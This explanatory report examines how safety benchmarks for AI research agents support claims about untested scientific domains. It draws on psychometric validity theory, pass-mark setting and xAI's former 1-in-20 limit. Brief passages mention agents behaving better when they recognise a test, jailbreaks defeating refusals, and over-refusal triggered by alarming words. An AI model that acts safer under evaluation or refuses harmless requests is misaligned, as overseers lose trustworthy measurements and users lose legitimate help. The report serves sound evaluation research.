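# Using benchmarks to certify AI research agents as safe in new scientific domains

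## Research agents, their safety tests and the basic terms of measurement

A research agent is a language model given tools and instructions to carry out scientific work over many steps, such as reading papers, designing an experiment, running it and interpreting the data. The software around the model (prompts, tools, memory and the logic that calls the model) is called the harness. Developers who want to show that an agent is safe usually turn first to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks or questions, called items.

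Science has more fields than any benchmark covers. A developer may test an agent in virology and organic chemistry, and a customer may then use it in toxicology. In this report, a domain is a scientific field or subfield in which an agent can be tested. Judging whether good results in tested domains are evidence of how an agent will behave in an untested one is a measurement problem. Psychologists and educational researchers have worked for about a century on problems of the same form: what a test score means, how consistent it would be if the test were repeated, and what conclusions it supports about situations outside the test.

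### What research agents can do

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, have documented one case in detail. Ginkgo runs a cloud laboratory in Boston, where robots carry out experiments sent as software instructions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) is the developer's own account, and *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, provides the laboratory details. The goal was a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. The ingredients interact, so the best combination is hard to guess.

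GPT-5 filled in the design for each plate of 384 small wells, with 78 mixtures to a plate and four copies of each. A validation program rejected designs that the robots could not physically run. The laboratory mixed and incubated the samples, measured the protein and sent the results to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote notebook entries with new hypotheses and designed the next batch. After six rounds, the best mixture produced the test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. OpenAI's announcement gives the total as more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, while Smith and colleagues report 29,527 on 480. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory had set the previous record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

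Ginkgo's staff still did a fair amount of the work. They prepared and loaded reagents, reformulated stock solutions when results from early replicates varied too much, bought extra chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved the DNA template and the cell extract. OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers only one protein in one reaction system.

Smith and colleagues report that the validation program enforced plate layout, standards, controls, replication and permitted reagent volumes. These are requirements for running an experiment, and a dangerous experiment can meet all of them. The limited list of reagents probably did more than the validation program to keep this project harmless.

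Connecting a model to a laboratory is also getting easier. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, a common driver that lets any harness operate any instrument with a programmable interface. The driver produces a reference file on what a device measures, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply, so an agent can run equipment it has never encountered. QuEra, a quantum computing company, gave an agent control over part of a laser system, and the agent developed a controller that recovers the laser's frequency lock without human help 99.3% of the time. But at Genentech, researchers had to steer Claude, Anthropic's model, towards recognising that foaming protein samples were a physical failure and not a software bug. Anthropic says integrating new hardware takes hours or minutes, which is faster than anyone writes a good safety benchmark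 for a new domain.

### Three kinds of safety test

People use the phrase "safety benchmark" for tests with quite different purposes, and confusing them can turn a warning into a reassurance.

A behaviour test measures whether the agent declines hazardous work or handles it safely. *SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) took hazardous substances and concepts from government and international regulations and used a language model to expand them into 3,000 harmful requests. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply broke a usage policy. Claude 4 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on broke the policy on 10.6% of requests, and DeepSeek-R1 on 84.9%. The pass rate is the share of items on which the agent's result counted as safe, so it is 89.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 15.1% for DeepSeek-R1.

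A capability test measures whether the agent can do hazardous work, and a low score counts towards safety. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote four-choice questions about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, so they could publish the test without revealing the dangerous knowledge itself. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Human experts answered only 21.1% of the questions correctly on the part that needs no images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a language model named Beam.

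A test of safe laboratory practice measures whether an agent notices hazards and plans around them to prevent accidents. The work itself may be entirely legitimate. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs of a workbench, a fume hood and a sink taken by a laboratory robot's cameras, and sets 164 tasks at four levels of danger. The agent should carry on with harmless tasks, make a check or correction in low-risk ones, stop and alert a person when the hazard is moderate, and refuse the most dangerous tasks outright.

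A score of 90% means something different on each kind of test. On a behaviour test, it means that nine in ten replies were safe, which is evidence for safety, though perhaps not enough. On WMDP, it means that the agent answered nine in ten questions correctly and so has most of the knowledge the test treats as a warning sign; its pass rate is 10%. On LABSHIELD's multiple-choice questions, 90% is close to the human figure of 92.0%, which is a reason to trust the agent in the lab but also a reason for some unease, because a careful and competent agent is useful to malicious users too.

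An agent that knows nothing can guess about 25% of WMDP's four-choice questions correctly. Because a wrong answer counts as a pass on this test, that agent's pass rate would be about 75%, so a certificate could not reasonably require 95%.

The kinds of test also overlap in what they measure. An agent can pass a behaviour item because it does not know the chemistry. Jiang and colleagues found that this explained a few of the harmless replies they collected, although most reflected successful safety training. On a capability test, an agent that declines to answer a WMDP question scores as if it were ignorant, but a jailbreak, meaning a prompt that defeats the refusal, would make the knowledge available again. An agent's behaviour hardly matters if it truly lacks the ability to do harm, but once it has that ability, the safety argument rests on its behaviour and any outside controls.

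Li, Pan and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, but that one with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. Both arguments are weaker for research agents. A harness with web search can supply facts that the model lacks, so a low score is less reassuring. An agent that can plan and revise six rounds of experiments has shown some ability to combine steps, so there is less reason to discount a high score.

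### The main scientific benchmarks

Two further collections are closer to the work of research agents. Zhu and colleagues published SciSafetyBench in 2025 together with SafeScientist, a research agent with built-in safeguards. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SciSafetyBench contains 240 high-risk research tasks and 120 tasks on the risks of using scientific tools. SciSafetyBench is mainly a behaviour test, though the tool tasks border on laboratory practice. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) covers economics, law and other fields that earlier benchmarks did not cover.

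Published question counts differ for two of the benchmarks. An early version of the WMDP paper gives 4,157 questions, while the comparison table in *SciHazard* lists 3,668. eWeek reported 322 questions for the Virology Capabilities Test when it came out in April 2025, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* puts the full set at 279. Beam's developers ran only the 107 of those that need no images. Anyone comparing two accuracy figures should first check that both developers ran the same questions.

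| Benchmark | Kind | Items | Domains | Format | Scoring | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Capability | 4,157 (early version) or 3,668 | 3: biosecurity, cybersecurity, chemical security | Four-choice questions | Accuracy | Li, Pan and colleagues |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Capability | 322 (at release) or 279 | 1: virology | Questions on laboratory practice, many with images | Accuracy | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
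| SOSBench | Behaviour | 3,000 | 6, with 500 items each: chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics, psychology | Open requests | Share of replies that break policy, with GPT-5 as judge | Jiang and colleagues |
| SciSafetyBench | Behaviour, partly practice | 240 research tasks and 120 tool tasks | 6: physics, chemistry, biology, materials science, information science, medicine | Research tasks and tool use, with 30 tools | Safety rating from 1 to 5 with GPT-4o as judge, reject rate, share of safe tool calls | Swaminathan and colleagues |
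| SciHazard | Behaviour | 2,400 hazardous and 600 harmless questions | 12, from chemistry to law | Open questions | Harm score built from severity, refusal and content | Li, Xiong and colleagues |
| LABSHIELD | Laboratory practice | 1,439 question pairs on 164 tasks | 3 laboratory areas: workbench, fume hood, sink | Multiple-choice and semi-open questions about robot camera images | Accuracy and a safety score | Sun and colleagues |

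The item counts for some of these tests overstate how much evidence they provide, because related questions tell an assessor less than the same number of unrelated ones. LABSHIELD's 1,439 questions are based on 164 tasks, nearly nine per task, and many SOSBench prompts are variations on a shared template or substance.

Most published scores are also for bare models, and a harness can change them substantially. Swaminathan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on SciSafetyBench in three forms. Its reject rate was 0% with no safety additions, 90% inside SafeScientist, and 95% inside SciTrace, their own extension of SafeScientist. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because they were testing their own harness, the benchmark was released with SafeScientist, and GPT-4o also supplied the safety ratings. But these problems probably don't explain all of the increase from 0% to 90%.

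Harnesses can also make a model less safe. Li, Xiong and colleagues found that deep research agents, which search and plan before they answer, had a mean harm score 32.3% higher than that of standard language models. The agents refused less often and gave more usable detail when they complied. SOSBench does not cover search tools or agents, which Jiang and colleagues name as a limitation. A pass rate for a model tested without a harness is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the agent a laboratory will install.

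### Construct, reliability and validity

A town might hold its driving tests only in dry weather. The examiner wants to know whether the candidate drives safely, but sees only forty minutes of driving and a score sheet. Psychologists call a property that nobody can observe directly, such as safe driving, a construct.

Reliability is how consistently a result would repeat with other items, scorers, runs or conditions of the same kind. A driving test is reliable if a candidate who passes would also pass on another day, on a similar route, with another examiner. A research agent's result can likewise vary from run to run, with the difficulty of the items and with the strictness of the judge.

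Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. The town's test may be extremely reliable and still give an insurer very little information about how someone drives in winter. A pass is good evidence that a person can drive safely on dry roads, but weak evidence that they can drive safely in all conditions.

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl considered properties for which no single outside measure could settle whether a test was right. They proposed stating a theory of how the property relates to other things, then checking whether scores behave as the theory predicts. Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) set out the mature form of the modern view, that validity belongs to an interpretation of scores and its uses, not to the test itself. Lin's *From Prompts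 to Constructs* (2027) applies this point to language models. If a questionnaire works for humans, a model's plausible answers don't show that it is also valid for the model, because a new kind of respondent changes what the score could mean.

Lin's framework includes five sources of evidence for an interpretation of test scores. Assessors can check whether the items sample the whole construct, whether the test-taker reaches its answers by the expected route, whether the answers relate to one another as theory predicts, whether scores correlate with outside measures as they should, and what happens when people act on the scores. Benchmark papers tend to offer plenty of evidence of the first kind and rather little of the others.

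Construct under-representation, one of two ways Messick said an interpretation can fail, means that the test omits part of the construct, as the dry-weather test omits rain and ice. On SOSBench, GPT-5 broke policy on 10.8% of biology requests, 12.2% of chemistry requests and 41.8% of pharmacology requests. A benchmark split equally between biology and chemistry would have given a pass rate of 88.5%, and would not have shown that the pass rate on pharmacology was 58.2%. Jiang and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks covered the weaker domains less.

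The other failure is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores partly reflect something other than the construct. A candidate who has memorised the test route, for example, gains marks for memory. Language models are very prone to this problem. Lin cites experiments in which trivial changes to prompt format, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Multiple-choice questions can also cause it, because the options may name a hazard that the agent should have spotted unaided. On LABSHIELD, GPT-4o answered 73.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly but had a safety score of 41.7% on the semi-open ones. The two percentages are on different scales, but human participants dropped only from 92.0% to 87.3%, so a harsher scale cannot explain the whole gap.

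In a behaviour test, the most common irrelevant influence may be vocabulary. An agent that refused every request containing the name of a pathogen would score very well on hazardous items without understanding what makes a request dangerous. SciHazard includes 600 harmless questions to detect this behaviour. In these questions, Li, Xiong and colleagues reused the alarming words from hazardous questions but changed the purpose to defence, detection or emergency response, so an agent that reacts to words alone refuses them too.

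Irrelevant influences can make an agent look either more dangerous or safer than it is. When lucky guesses raise a capability score, the agent looks more dangerous, and the result is a false alarm. When a poorly built harness or a refusal lowers that score, the agent looks safer. An assessor should therefore worry most about whatever could lower the score on a capability test, or raise it on a behaviour test, where a higher score indicates safer behaviour.

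Denny Borsboom and colleagues set a stricter standard than Messick did. They argued in 2004 that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in whatever takes the test and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. This standard is hard to apply to research agents because "declines hazardous work" might describe either a single disposition that operates in every domain or a set of separately trained habits, such as one for pathogens and another for explosives, with little for controlled drugs. GPT-5's uneven results on SOSBench suggest separate habits, although pharmacology requests may simply be harder to distinguish from ordinary medical questions. If the habits are separate, adding more items in the tested domains will not show how the agent behaves in a new one.

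## Stating the safety claim and setting the pass mark

Suppose a developer has given its research agent a behaviour test of 240 hazardous requests, 40 in each of six domains: virology, bacteriology, organic chemistry, pharmacology, materials science and nuclear physics. The agent handled all of them safely. The developer now wants to sell the agent to toxicology laboratories and tells them it is safe, although the test included no toxicology requests.

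### From "safe" to a testable claim

Nobody could check that statement, because it doesn't specify what would count as evidence against it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish between a loose background concept, such as safety, an explicit definition of it, the benchmark, and the scores. They observe that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the loose concept to the benchmark. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a template for the missing definition: the amount of a concept in a population of instances. Here the amount is a share, the concept is an unsafe reply, and the instances are the hazardous requests that toxicology staff will make.

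A fuller version of the developer's claim might read:

> Version 2.0 of the agent will give usable help with poisoning people in response to fewer than 1 in 50 hazardous requests from registered toxicology laboratory staff who are planning, running or interpreting experiments. The developer makes this claim with 95% confidence for the agent in its standard harness, with literature search and control of a liquid-handling robot.

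The wording is clumsy, but each part limits the claim. It specifies the harness because the same model can behave very differently in another one. It specifies registered staff, so it does not cover someone who has stolen a password and studied jailbreaks. It covers only poisoning, so a laboratory worried about fires needs a separate claim about safe laboratory practice.

The failure rate needs a stated denominator. If only one request in a thousand is hazardous, an agent that fails on 1 in 50 hazardous requests fails on 1 in 50,000 requests overall. A developer could truthfully quote the second figure and still mislead customers.

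The confidence level describes the test procedure. At 95% confidence, an agent whose true failure rate is 1 in 50 or worse would pass by luck at most 5% of the time.

### Kane's chain of inferences

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, developed the most widely used method for connecting a score to a claim like this one. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) complained that testers had detailed instructions for collecting evidence but hardly any for deciding which evidence to collect. He thought they were therefore liable to collect whatever was easiest, and could make quick progress without knowing whether they were heading in the right direction.

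Kane's remedy was to write out the reasoning from score to decision and then look for evidence on its most doubtful assumptions. The mature version is in his 2013 article *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. It usually has four inferences, which in the developer's case connect five statements:

1. The agent produced 240 transcripts.
2. All 240 transcripts were safe. (Scoring)
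3. The agent would handle more than 98% of similar items in the six domains safely. (Generalisation)
4. The agent would fail on fewer than 1 in 50 hazardous requests in toxicology laboratories. (Extrapolation)
5. The developer should sell the agent to those laboratories. (Decision)

*The interpretation-use argument* (Raymond, Dai and McAllister, 2024) applies the method to a workplace assessment of student exercise physiologists, using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of everyday arguments. In Toulmin's example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject, because people born there generally are. That general rule is the warrant, and a rebuttal is a circumstance in which the rule fails, such as Harry having become an American citizen. The conclusion of each inference is the starting fact for the next.

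**Scoring** assumes that the judge marks unsafe replies as unsafe and sees everything the agent did. A judge model might mark a reply as safe because it opens with a stern warning, even though a complete protocol follows. A judge that reads only the final answer might miss that the agent ordered the precursor at step 14. A crashed harness can also produce a "safe" transcript in which the agent did nothing. Good evidence for later parts of the argument cannot correct such errors. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) makes this point about biased automated scoring, which undermines a validity argument however good the rest of it is.

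**Generalisation** assumes that the 240 items are a fair and sufficiently large sample of similar items, and that the result would repeat on another run with another judge. Contamination would defeat it, because a perfect score may reflect memory if the developer trained the agent on these items or close paraphrases. A much worse result on fresh items written to the same specification would also defeat it.

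Extrapolation needs the most care here because it involves two steps, from test conditions to real use and from six domains to a seventh. The developer should write them down separately because evidence for one may not support the other. For example, logs from virology laboratories would be evidence about real use but would contain hardly anything about toxicology.

A benchmark result could fail to hold in real use if the agent behaves better when it recognises a test, or if a user spreads a hazardous project over many innocent-looking sessions. Hazardous requests can also be harder to recognise in the new domain. A request to make something more lethal stands out in virology, but toxicologists routinely ask how poisons kill and at what dose, so an agent that relies on alarming words will have trouble telling hazardous requests from ordinary ones. GPT-5's much weaker results in pharmacology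 than in biology on SOSBench show that neighbouring fields can differ this much.

The **Decision** inference assumes that 1 in 50 is low enough, and that selling the agent is better than the alternatives, such as selling it with a human approving each experiment. Kane notes in a 1990 paper that justifying an action from a test score requires assumptions about the value of the possible outcomes. A tenfold rise in hazardous requests could invalidate this inference even if the agent stayed the same. Raymond and colleagues explain that language testers also ask whether using the test does good overall. For example, a laboratory that dismissed its safety officer after reading the certificate might become less safe even if the certificate was accurate.

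Kane did not intend the four inferences as a checklist, and Raymond and colleagues used six. They also discuss a trade-off that Kane called the reliability/validity paradox. Identical prompts in a simulated laboratory make results repeatable, which supports generalisation, but they also make the test less like the actual work, which weakens extrapolation.

Strong evidence for one inference does not make up for weak evidence for another. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, quotes Kane: "A chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link". An assessor who is 90% sure of each of four inferences, given the ones before it, should be only about 66% sure that the whole argument holds (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Reynolds adds that separately supported inferences may not connect if one study ends with a different system or population from the one where the next begins.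 The developer's 240 passes are evidence for scoring and generalisation, but they provide almost no support for the move to toxicology.

### What gives a score its meaning

Evaluators could observe and count an agent's unsafe replies in a toxicology laboratory. The best evidence about those replies would come from a set of toxicology test items. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) say in *Measurement to Meaning* that evaluators should ideally measure what the claim is about. When they cannot, they have to infer safety from another score, and researchers disagree about what makes that inference legitimate.

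Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim that an evaluation is meant to support. If an AI system solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems accurately, that is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but poor evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The second claim is much further from what the evaluators measured, so it needs much more support.

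The argument for reusing existing benchmarks is largely practical. Nobody can build a new evaluation for every claim, and a benchmark that doesn't measure reasoning well may still support a narrower claim. For example, if Olympiad scores reliably predict textbook scores, someone who only needs that prediction can use it without settling what "mathematical reasoning" is.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, objects that inference-centred approaches like Kane's give little help in working out what a test measures. This matters because people who hear that a model can reason will expect it to have the abilities of a person who reasons well, including related ones that nobody tested. Freiesleben wants researchers to begin with a nomological network, the kind of theory that Cronbach and Meehl proposed, which links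 the construct to particular tasks and to other constructs.

Researchers would then build a benchmark for each task and check, across many models, whether the scores correlate as the theory predicts. For instance, reasoning scores should rise with working memory and have no relation to emotional intelligence. When the data don't match the theory, either the benchmark or the theory may be wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first. He thinks this kind of testing is more feasible for models than for people, since a model can take any number of tests.

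There are two good reasons to doubt that a network would be enough. Lin warns that correlations between measures can shift from one model, prompt or test format to another, which leaves no stable network to interpret. Reynolds points out that even a well-supported network for a bare model may not hold once a developer adds tools and turns the model into an application.

The two camps partly agree. Salaudeen and colleagues also call for a nomological network when a claim depends on a construct, and say that AI research still lacks an explicit one. Freiesleben accepts that the approaches can complement each other.

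The disagreement matters most when a safety claim extends beyond the tested domains. If the developer claimed only that its agent would pass more items like the 240, it could follow Salaudeen and colleagues and do without a theory of why the agent declines. To extend the claim to toxicology, for which it has no items, the developer has to assume that the passes come from a single disposition to decline hazardous work rather than separate habits. That disposition is a construct, so Freiesleben's requirement applies. If the disposition exists, models that do well in one domain should tend to do well in the others, and their pass rates should not just reflect how often they refuse harmless requests. The developer cannot test either prediction with its perfect score, because the score comes from one agent and does not vary.

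A low score on a capability test such as WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge, is reassuring if the agent also does badly at laboratory troubleshooting. But if the agent is excellent at ordinary microbiology, the low score looks more like refusal or suppressed knowledge than ignorance.

Checking predictions against real outcomes would be better still, but for rare harms there may be no outcomes to check against. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues but leaves out criterion validity, the comparison with an established outside standard, because no such standard existed for its subject.

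### Setting the pass mark by expert judgement

The developer also has to decide, before it runs the test, how many failures it will accept. Many licensing boards make the same decision using a method that the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. A panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just good enough, and each expert estimates the chance that this candidate would get each item right. The organisers average the estimates for each item and add up the averages to get the pass mark.

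Suppose 180 of the developer's items are blatant requests and 60 are subtle. The panel thinks a barely acceptable agent would pass 99% of the blatant items and 90% of the subtle ones. Its expected score is 178.2 + 54 = 232.2, which is rounded up to a pass mark of 233 out of 240, so an agent can fail seven items and still pass.

Experts who set a pass mark for nurses or pilots have usually supervised many borderline ones, but nobody has much experience of borderline research agents, so the estimates may be little more than precise-looking guesses. The panel also never has to consider how much harm a failure would do.

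A total score also lets an agent make up for a terrible failure by passing many easy items. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (Davis-Becker and Buckendahl, 2011) discusses a remedy that some professional certification programmes use, which is to refuse certification to any candidate who makes one of certain very serious errors, whatever their total score. The developer could treat a workable protocol for a nerve agent as such an error and still allow a few failures on minor items.

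### Setting the pass mark from costs

A more explicit approach is to work out how much harm the errors would cause. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that a claim can be invalid even when the property is measured perfectly, if the threshold does not fit the consequences of misclassification. The invented figures below illustrate the calculation.

Suppose the agent is worth $200,000 a year to toxicology laboratories, which will make 20 hazardous requests a year between them. Suppose also that an unsafe reply does $500,000 of damage on average. An agent with failure rate *f* causes expected annual damage of 20 × *f* × $500,000. This equals the benefit when *f* is 0.02, so the tolerable failure rate is 1 in 50.

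The tolerable rate of unsafe replies depends heavily on the worst case. If one unsafe reply in a thousand also contributed to a disaster costing $50 billion, the average damage per unsafe reply would rise by $50 million and the tolerable rate would drop to about 1 in 5,000. A test of 240 items is far too small to demonstrate a rate that low. The calculation should also include damage to everyone affected, because a developer that counted only its own revenue and legal bills would choose a laxer limit.

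Costs also determine how sure the developer needs to be. Suppose the agent will either be almost perfect in toxicology or fail on 40% of hazardous requests, roughly GPT-5's rate in pharmacology. Wrongly rejecting the good agent forfeits $200,000. Wrongly approving the bad one causes eight unsafe replies and $4 million of damage, or $3.8 million after subtracting the benefit. If *p* is the probability that the agent is bad, approval makes sense only when

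*p* × $3.8 million < (1 − *p*) × $200,000,

which means *p* must be below 5%. In other words, a person who insists on being 95% sure is treating a wrong approval as 19 times as costly as a wrong rejection. (This is the probability that a particular agent is bad, and depends partly on what the assessor believed beforehand. A 95% confidence level is a property of the test procedure, so the two are related but not interchangeable.) For a possible mass poisoning, a ratio of 19 seems far too low.

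The pass mark has to be stricter than the tolerable failure rate, because luck can make an agent's score better than its true rate. If the developer permitted four failures, the most that a 2% rate allows in 240 items, an agent that truly failed on 1 in 50 would pass 47% of the time. If the developer permits only one failure, so that the pass mark is 239 out of 240, the figure falls to 4.6%. Both figures assume that the items are independent and representative. This pass mark is much stricter than the panel's 233. The agent's perfect score meets both marks, but only for the kinds of request that the items represent.

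### xAI's limit of 1 in 20

Few developers have published a numerical pass mark. xAI (now SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit), which makes the Grok models, did. It worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to build an internal benchmark of harmless and restricted questions in biology and chemistry. Its safety framework of 30 December 2025 allowed deployment only if a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions (xAI, 2025).

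xAI's safety claim was incomplete. It gave a failure rate and two broad domains but no confidence level or number of questions, so an outsider could not judge how easily a model might pass by luck. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates developers' safety practices, objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI did not specify whether the failure-rate limit applied with or without jailbreaks. The LessWrong version adds that xAI had not said whether it met the limit, and calls such thresholds nearly meaningless.

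That verdict is a little harsh, but models that behave very differently can have the same 1 in 20 rate. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, a user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Another model might answer the same 5% of questions every time. Rephrasing a refused question would then achieve nothing, but anyone who asked one of the answered questions would get help on the first try. xAI gave no calculation from costs to support the 1 in 20 figure. The same document also gave no calculation for its limit of 1 in 2 for dishonest answers on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure.

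Even so, the limit was more specific than what most developers offered. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies and scored all of them below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition.

The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June drops the 1-in-20 limit and sets no numerical threshold in its place. It refers instead to risk tiers, safety margins and an overall judgement based on all the available evidence. This has some merit, because a single pass rate should not settle Kane's decision step, and the new framework does take into account red-teaming by human experts and the reliability of the evaluations. But xAI does not say what result would stop a release. Stelling and colleagues argue that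 explicit tolerances make it visible when a company weakens its standards. The removal of the 1-in-20 limit is easy to notice because it was a number, but outsiders will probably have no way to tell if xAI relaxes its present standard.

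## Mapping the hazardous tasks a test must represent

A pass mark of 239 out of 240 supports the developer's claim only if the 240 items represent the requests the claim covers. Content validity is how well the items represent those requests.

### Content validity as a sampling problem

*Validity evidence based on test content* (Sireci and Faulkner-Bond, 2014) quotes an early definition of content validity from Lennon (1956). By this definition, a test has content validity to the extent that a person's responses to its items are a representative sample of the responses they would give across a universe of real or hypothetical situations.

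The developer's universe is every hazardous request that toxicology staff will make of the agent. Nobody can list all those requests, so test designers list kinds of task instead. In a test plan, they divide these kinds into cells, decide how many items each cell gets, and record the cells that get none. A plan for a school mathematics test, for example, might cross content areas such as algebra and geometry with levels of thinking from recall to analysis.

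Designers of licensing exams usually get their list of tasks from a practice analysis, a study of what people in the occupation do. The developer could similarly ask several toxicology laboratories what work they would give the agent. Specialists would then work out how each task could be deliberately misused and how it could go wrong by accident. If part of the domain is too difficult to measure, the plan should list it as an omission.

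Freiesleben points out that content validity requires a theoretical justification for the tasks, the items and the definition of an error, as well as fair sampling. A test built from a random sample of real toxicology requests would still mislead if its designers did not count help with obtaining a poison as help with poisoning.

### A test plan for the developer's agent

The developer's claim names three stages of research: planning, running and interpreting experiments. A test plan can pair each stage with three types of hazard. In deliberate misuse, the user openly asks for something harmful. In concealed harm, the request looks like ordinary work but would help someone cause harm. In an accident, nobody intends harm, but the agent's plan or action endangers people.

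*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) contains 61 routine biology tasks and 46 red-team tasks that hide a hazard. Most come with files, such as protocols or datasets, which the agent may have to examine before it can notice a hazard.

Seven domains (the six tested ones and toxicology), three stages and three types of hazard make 63 cells. Suppose the developer sorts its 240 items and finds the same pattern in every tested domain, with the blatant requests under deliberate misuse and the subtle ones under concealed harm:

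| Items in each tested domain | Deliberate misuse | Concealed harm | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Running | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Interpreting | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The plan has 30 cells with items and 33 empty ones, including all nine for toxicology. The empty accident cells do not matter for this claim, which covers only poisoning, but the empty cells for concealed harm at the interpreting stage are a gap. A user might upload what looks like pesticide data and ask which compounds are most dangerous to humans, and the developer does not know how its agent would respond.

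*BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a similar way to check existing benchmarks for thin coverage, by holding the ability fixed and varying one facet, such as the programming language in a test of code generation. If the developer varies the stage of research, it finds 168 items on planning, 48 on running and only 24 on interpreting.

Sireci and Faulkner-Bond describe a rule of thumb from Webb's method in educational testing, which is to have at least six items in each broad content area. Applying that rule to every cell would be stricter than Webb intended. The developer would need 378 items, and only 18 of its cells now have six or more. Even six items are very few for a safety claim, because an agent that fails on 30% of the requests in a cell has about a 12% chance of passing all six.

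Finer plans quickly get out of hand. Separating tasks that use the laboratory robot from tasks that don't doubles the number of cells to 126. Separating single requests from projects spread over many sessions doubles it again to 252, which is more cells than the developer has items. (SciHazard's grid of substance, stage and obstacle multiplies in the same way.)

The developer can merge cells, but should record the assumption that the agent behaves the same way in all of them. It can also test a random sample of cells. The pass rate would then still estimate the average over the whole grid, but nobody would learn how the agent behaves in any particular untested cell.

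Some designers give every category of task the same number of items. *BioDisclose* (2026), for example, covers six biomedical domains with four scenarios each. Equal numbers make the domains easy to compare, but they also give each domain equal weight in the overall pass rate, and the mix of requests in a real laboratory may be very different.

The difference can be large. Suppose an agent never fails on open requests but fails on 8% of concealed ones. A quarter of the developer's items are concealed, so the agent's expected failure rate on the test is 2%, exactly the 1 in 50 limit. In a toxicology laboratory, perhaps 80% of hazardous requests would be concealed, because registered staff planning a murder would have good reason to hide it. The failure rate there would be 6.4%, or about 1 in 16. Test designers can correct for this by reporting a pass rate for each cell and weighting it by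 how often the developer expects that kind of request. They can then put most of their items where failures would do the most harm, without distorting the overall figure.

People who didn't write the items should check which cell each one belongs in. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond recommend at least ten subject experts, and cite a criterion under which an item fits its cell if seven out of ten agree. Experts who can see the intended cell may agree with it out of politeness. The developer could instead hide the plan, ask the experts to rate how similar pairs of items are, and see whether items from the same cell cluster together. The developer's 240 items form 28,680 pairs, so each expert could rate only a sample.

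### What designers of benchmarks actually do

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers build language-model benchmarks. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model cut them to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 benchmarks and coded each one using the same list of questions.

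Most of the benchmarks (78.2%) came with a definition of what they measured, although nearly half of those definitions were contested. Designers relied entirely on convenience sampling, taking items from readily available datasets, for 12.3% of the benchmarks and partly for another 27.0%. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. More encouragingly, 55.2% at least partly used targeted sampling, in which designers define a space of tasks and deliberately choose items within it, which is close to filling in a test plan. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

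Convenience sampling can introduce a bias that is easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score does not predict how accurate it will be with larger numbers. A safety benchmark built from the poisons in standard textbooks could have a similar flaw, since developers may have trained their models to be careful about those same poisons.

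In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues call representation a trade-off between completeness and cost, which forces designers to test some kinds of generalisation and assume others.

The review's percentages are approximate. When reviewers coded 46 of the articles twice, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). The review also misses benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a major conference, which probably include many of the safety tests that matter most for research agents.

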